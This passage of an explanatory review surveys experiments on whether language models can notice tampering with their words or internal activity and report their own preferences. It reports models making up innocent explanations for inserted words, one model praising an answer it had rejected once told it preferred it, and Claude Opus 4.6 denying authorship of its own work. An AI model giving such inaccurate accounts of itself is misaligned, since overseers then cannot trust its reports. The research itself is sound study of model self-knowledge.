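Wang and colleagues found that models almost never remarked on inserted text unless asked. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) studied such unprompted reactions in 19 open models. Each model answered 100 factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced that word with an unrelated one, such as "canoe", before the model computed the next token. Cetoli repeated every question with 100 different replacement words and with the phrase "Mandela effect", the name of a kind of false memory.

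All 19 models reacted internally to the swaps, becoming less certain and giving lower probabilities to the next words they wrote. Any system that predicts text would probably do this after reading nonsense, so it is weak evidence of noticing. The size of the reaction also didn't predict how often a model commented on the odd word. The model with the largest reaction, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 13 percent of its replies. Qwen2.5-14B reacted about a third as strongly and commented in 46 percent, the highest rate of any model, while the lowest rate was 1 percent.

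Fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that something had replaced a word. Most replies became incoherent or repetitive, or got stuck on the odd word. When the models explained the word, they usually gave an innocent cause:

- One model answered that a week has seven days, added "Rowboat", and apologised for its mistake.
- A model whose answer was full of scarves said that it had been trying to be playful.
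- Another decided that the user had made a typing error.

These are sensible guesses, since most strange words in ordinary text come from typing errors and jokes, and almost never from software secretly replacing "the". Many of the speakers who heard the wrong word through their headphones similarly concluded that they had slipped, but they knew from experience that they sometimes slip. A model may apologise because people in its training text do, without anything inside it that corresponds to a slip.

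The test also made an accurate explanation very difficult, because the software kept replacing words while the model explained. One model had worked out what was happening, but its explanation came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Nobody told the models that tampering was possible. Three other language models judged the replies.

Models can also invent reasons for a choice they didn't make. In Wu's pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false claims about its preferences. In one case where it accepted the claim, it had originally called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, but praised it as clear and focused once Wu said it had preferred that answer. People holding the wrong photograph did much the same, though a model trained to be agreeable might justify the false choice without having lost track of its real one.

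### Noticing a change without identifying it

Models can sometimes detect that something has changed without being able to identify what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, told two large open models that a researcher might plant a "thought" in them, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. They planted 821 concepts at various depths in the networks. At the best depth, Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought in 54 percent of coherent replies and Llama-3.1-405B in 32 percent. Neither reported one in the 80 trials without a planted concept. But even at the best depths, the models named the right concept in only 14 and 13 percent of replies, respectively.

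Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 75 percent of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones often later. When the researchers planted the concept before the reply but not during it, Qwen detected it about as often but was less likely to mention it, at least when they had planted it in the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual, and that they name the right concept mainly because the planted activity makes them more likely to talk about that concept.

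Some of the positive reports may reflect a general tendency to say yes. In one setting, 29 percent of Qwen's replies included the claim that it felt as though it had hands. Reports of planted thoughts were more common than that, but the claims about hands show that Qwen's reports aren't very reliable.

Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people make up explanations for things they have no access to. The resemblance is loose, because the stocking shoppers didn't notice anything unusual. A reason like "the knit" also at least suits stockings, whereas "apple" has nothing to do with the planted concept.

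There is also evidence that models retain more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in a smaller Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, then stopped planting it before asking the model whether it had detected one. Planting a concept barely changed the probability that the model answered yes, from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. But when the researchers added a text explaining how a model could detect such a change, the probability was 39.9 percent with a planted concept and 0.8 percent without one. When the model had to pick the concept from a list of nine, it almost always recognised "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". The signal was strong in the middle layers and faded in the last few.

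The same explanatory text made a 70-billion-parameter Llama less accurate, so none of these rates holds for models in general. Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that picking the right concept from a list shows that a model recognizes it, since planting a concept might just make the model more likely to choose its name.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models are detecting. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody planted a thought. Four open models often reported a planted thought on these trials too, despite instructions to distinguish the two cases. The models may have detected only that their state was unusual, not whether the prompt or tampering had caused it.

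Even an accurate report may require little self-knowledge. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. At the best setting, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's activity was right 99.1 percent of the time, and the classifier reached 37 percent even on an untrained network with random parameters. The change is easy to detect, so a model could learn to report it without any general ability to examine its own workings.

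Language models can learn to report changes to their internal activity. Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that none of eight fairly small open models could do this reliably, but a model trained specifically for the task identified all 100 changes correctly and raised no false alarms in 100 runs without a change.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel to the study of rental homes. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had five random weights for features like ceiling height, and the models saw examples of the choices but never the weights. The researchers inferred the learned weights from the models' later choices, and asked the models in separate conversations how much each feature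 mattered.

| Model | Before preference training | After preference training | After training to report weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations between the weights a model reported and the weights the preference-trained model used. The low figures in the first column mean that the models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense. In the last stage, the researchers taught the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also helped with characters whose preferences the researchers had never taught, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

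People choosing between homes reached average correlations of 0.80 to 0.86 without any training, and 0.57 when choosing between films. The comparison with the models is only approximate, because the human figures average a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figure is calculated across all the characters at once. The models' task was harder in one respect, because they couldn't look back at their choices, whereas a person who has just made 100 choices can remember some of them.

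Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught a model to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly, without the model examining how it chooses. People can know their tastes in a similar way, so the human result has the same weakness. But the people settled on their own preferences, while the researchers trained preferences into the models.

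### How far the results apply to today's models

Most of the models in these experiments are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026. Plunkett and colleagues used models from 2024, and the most capable model Lindsey tested was Claude Opus 4.1. Cetoli used only models that could fit on a single graphics processor. Wang and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but stronger ones have since appeared.

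Newer models aren't necessarily better at recognising their own words. Lindsey found the strongest effects in the most capable models he tested, while Cetoli found no clear link between a model's size and whether it noticed. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at telling original replies from replaced ones. In another, which used records of programming work, it denied having written almost everything, including most of the successful work it had done itself.
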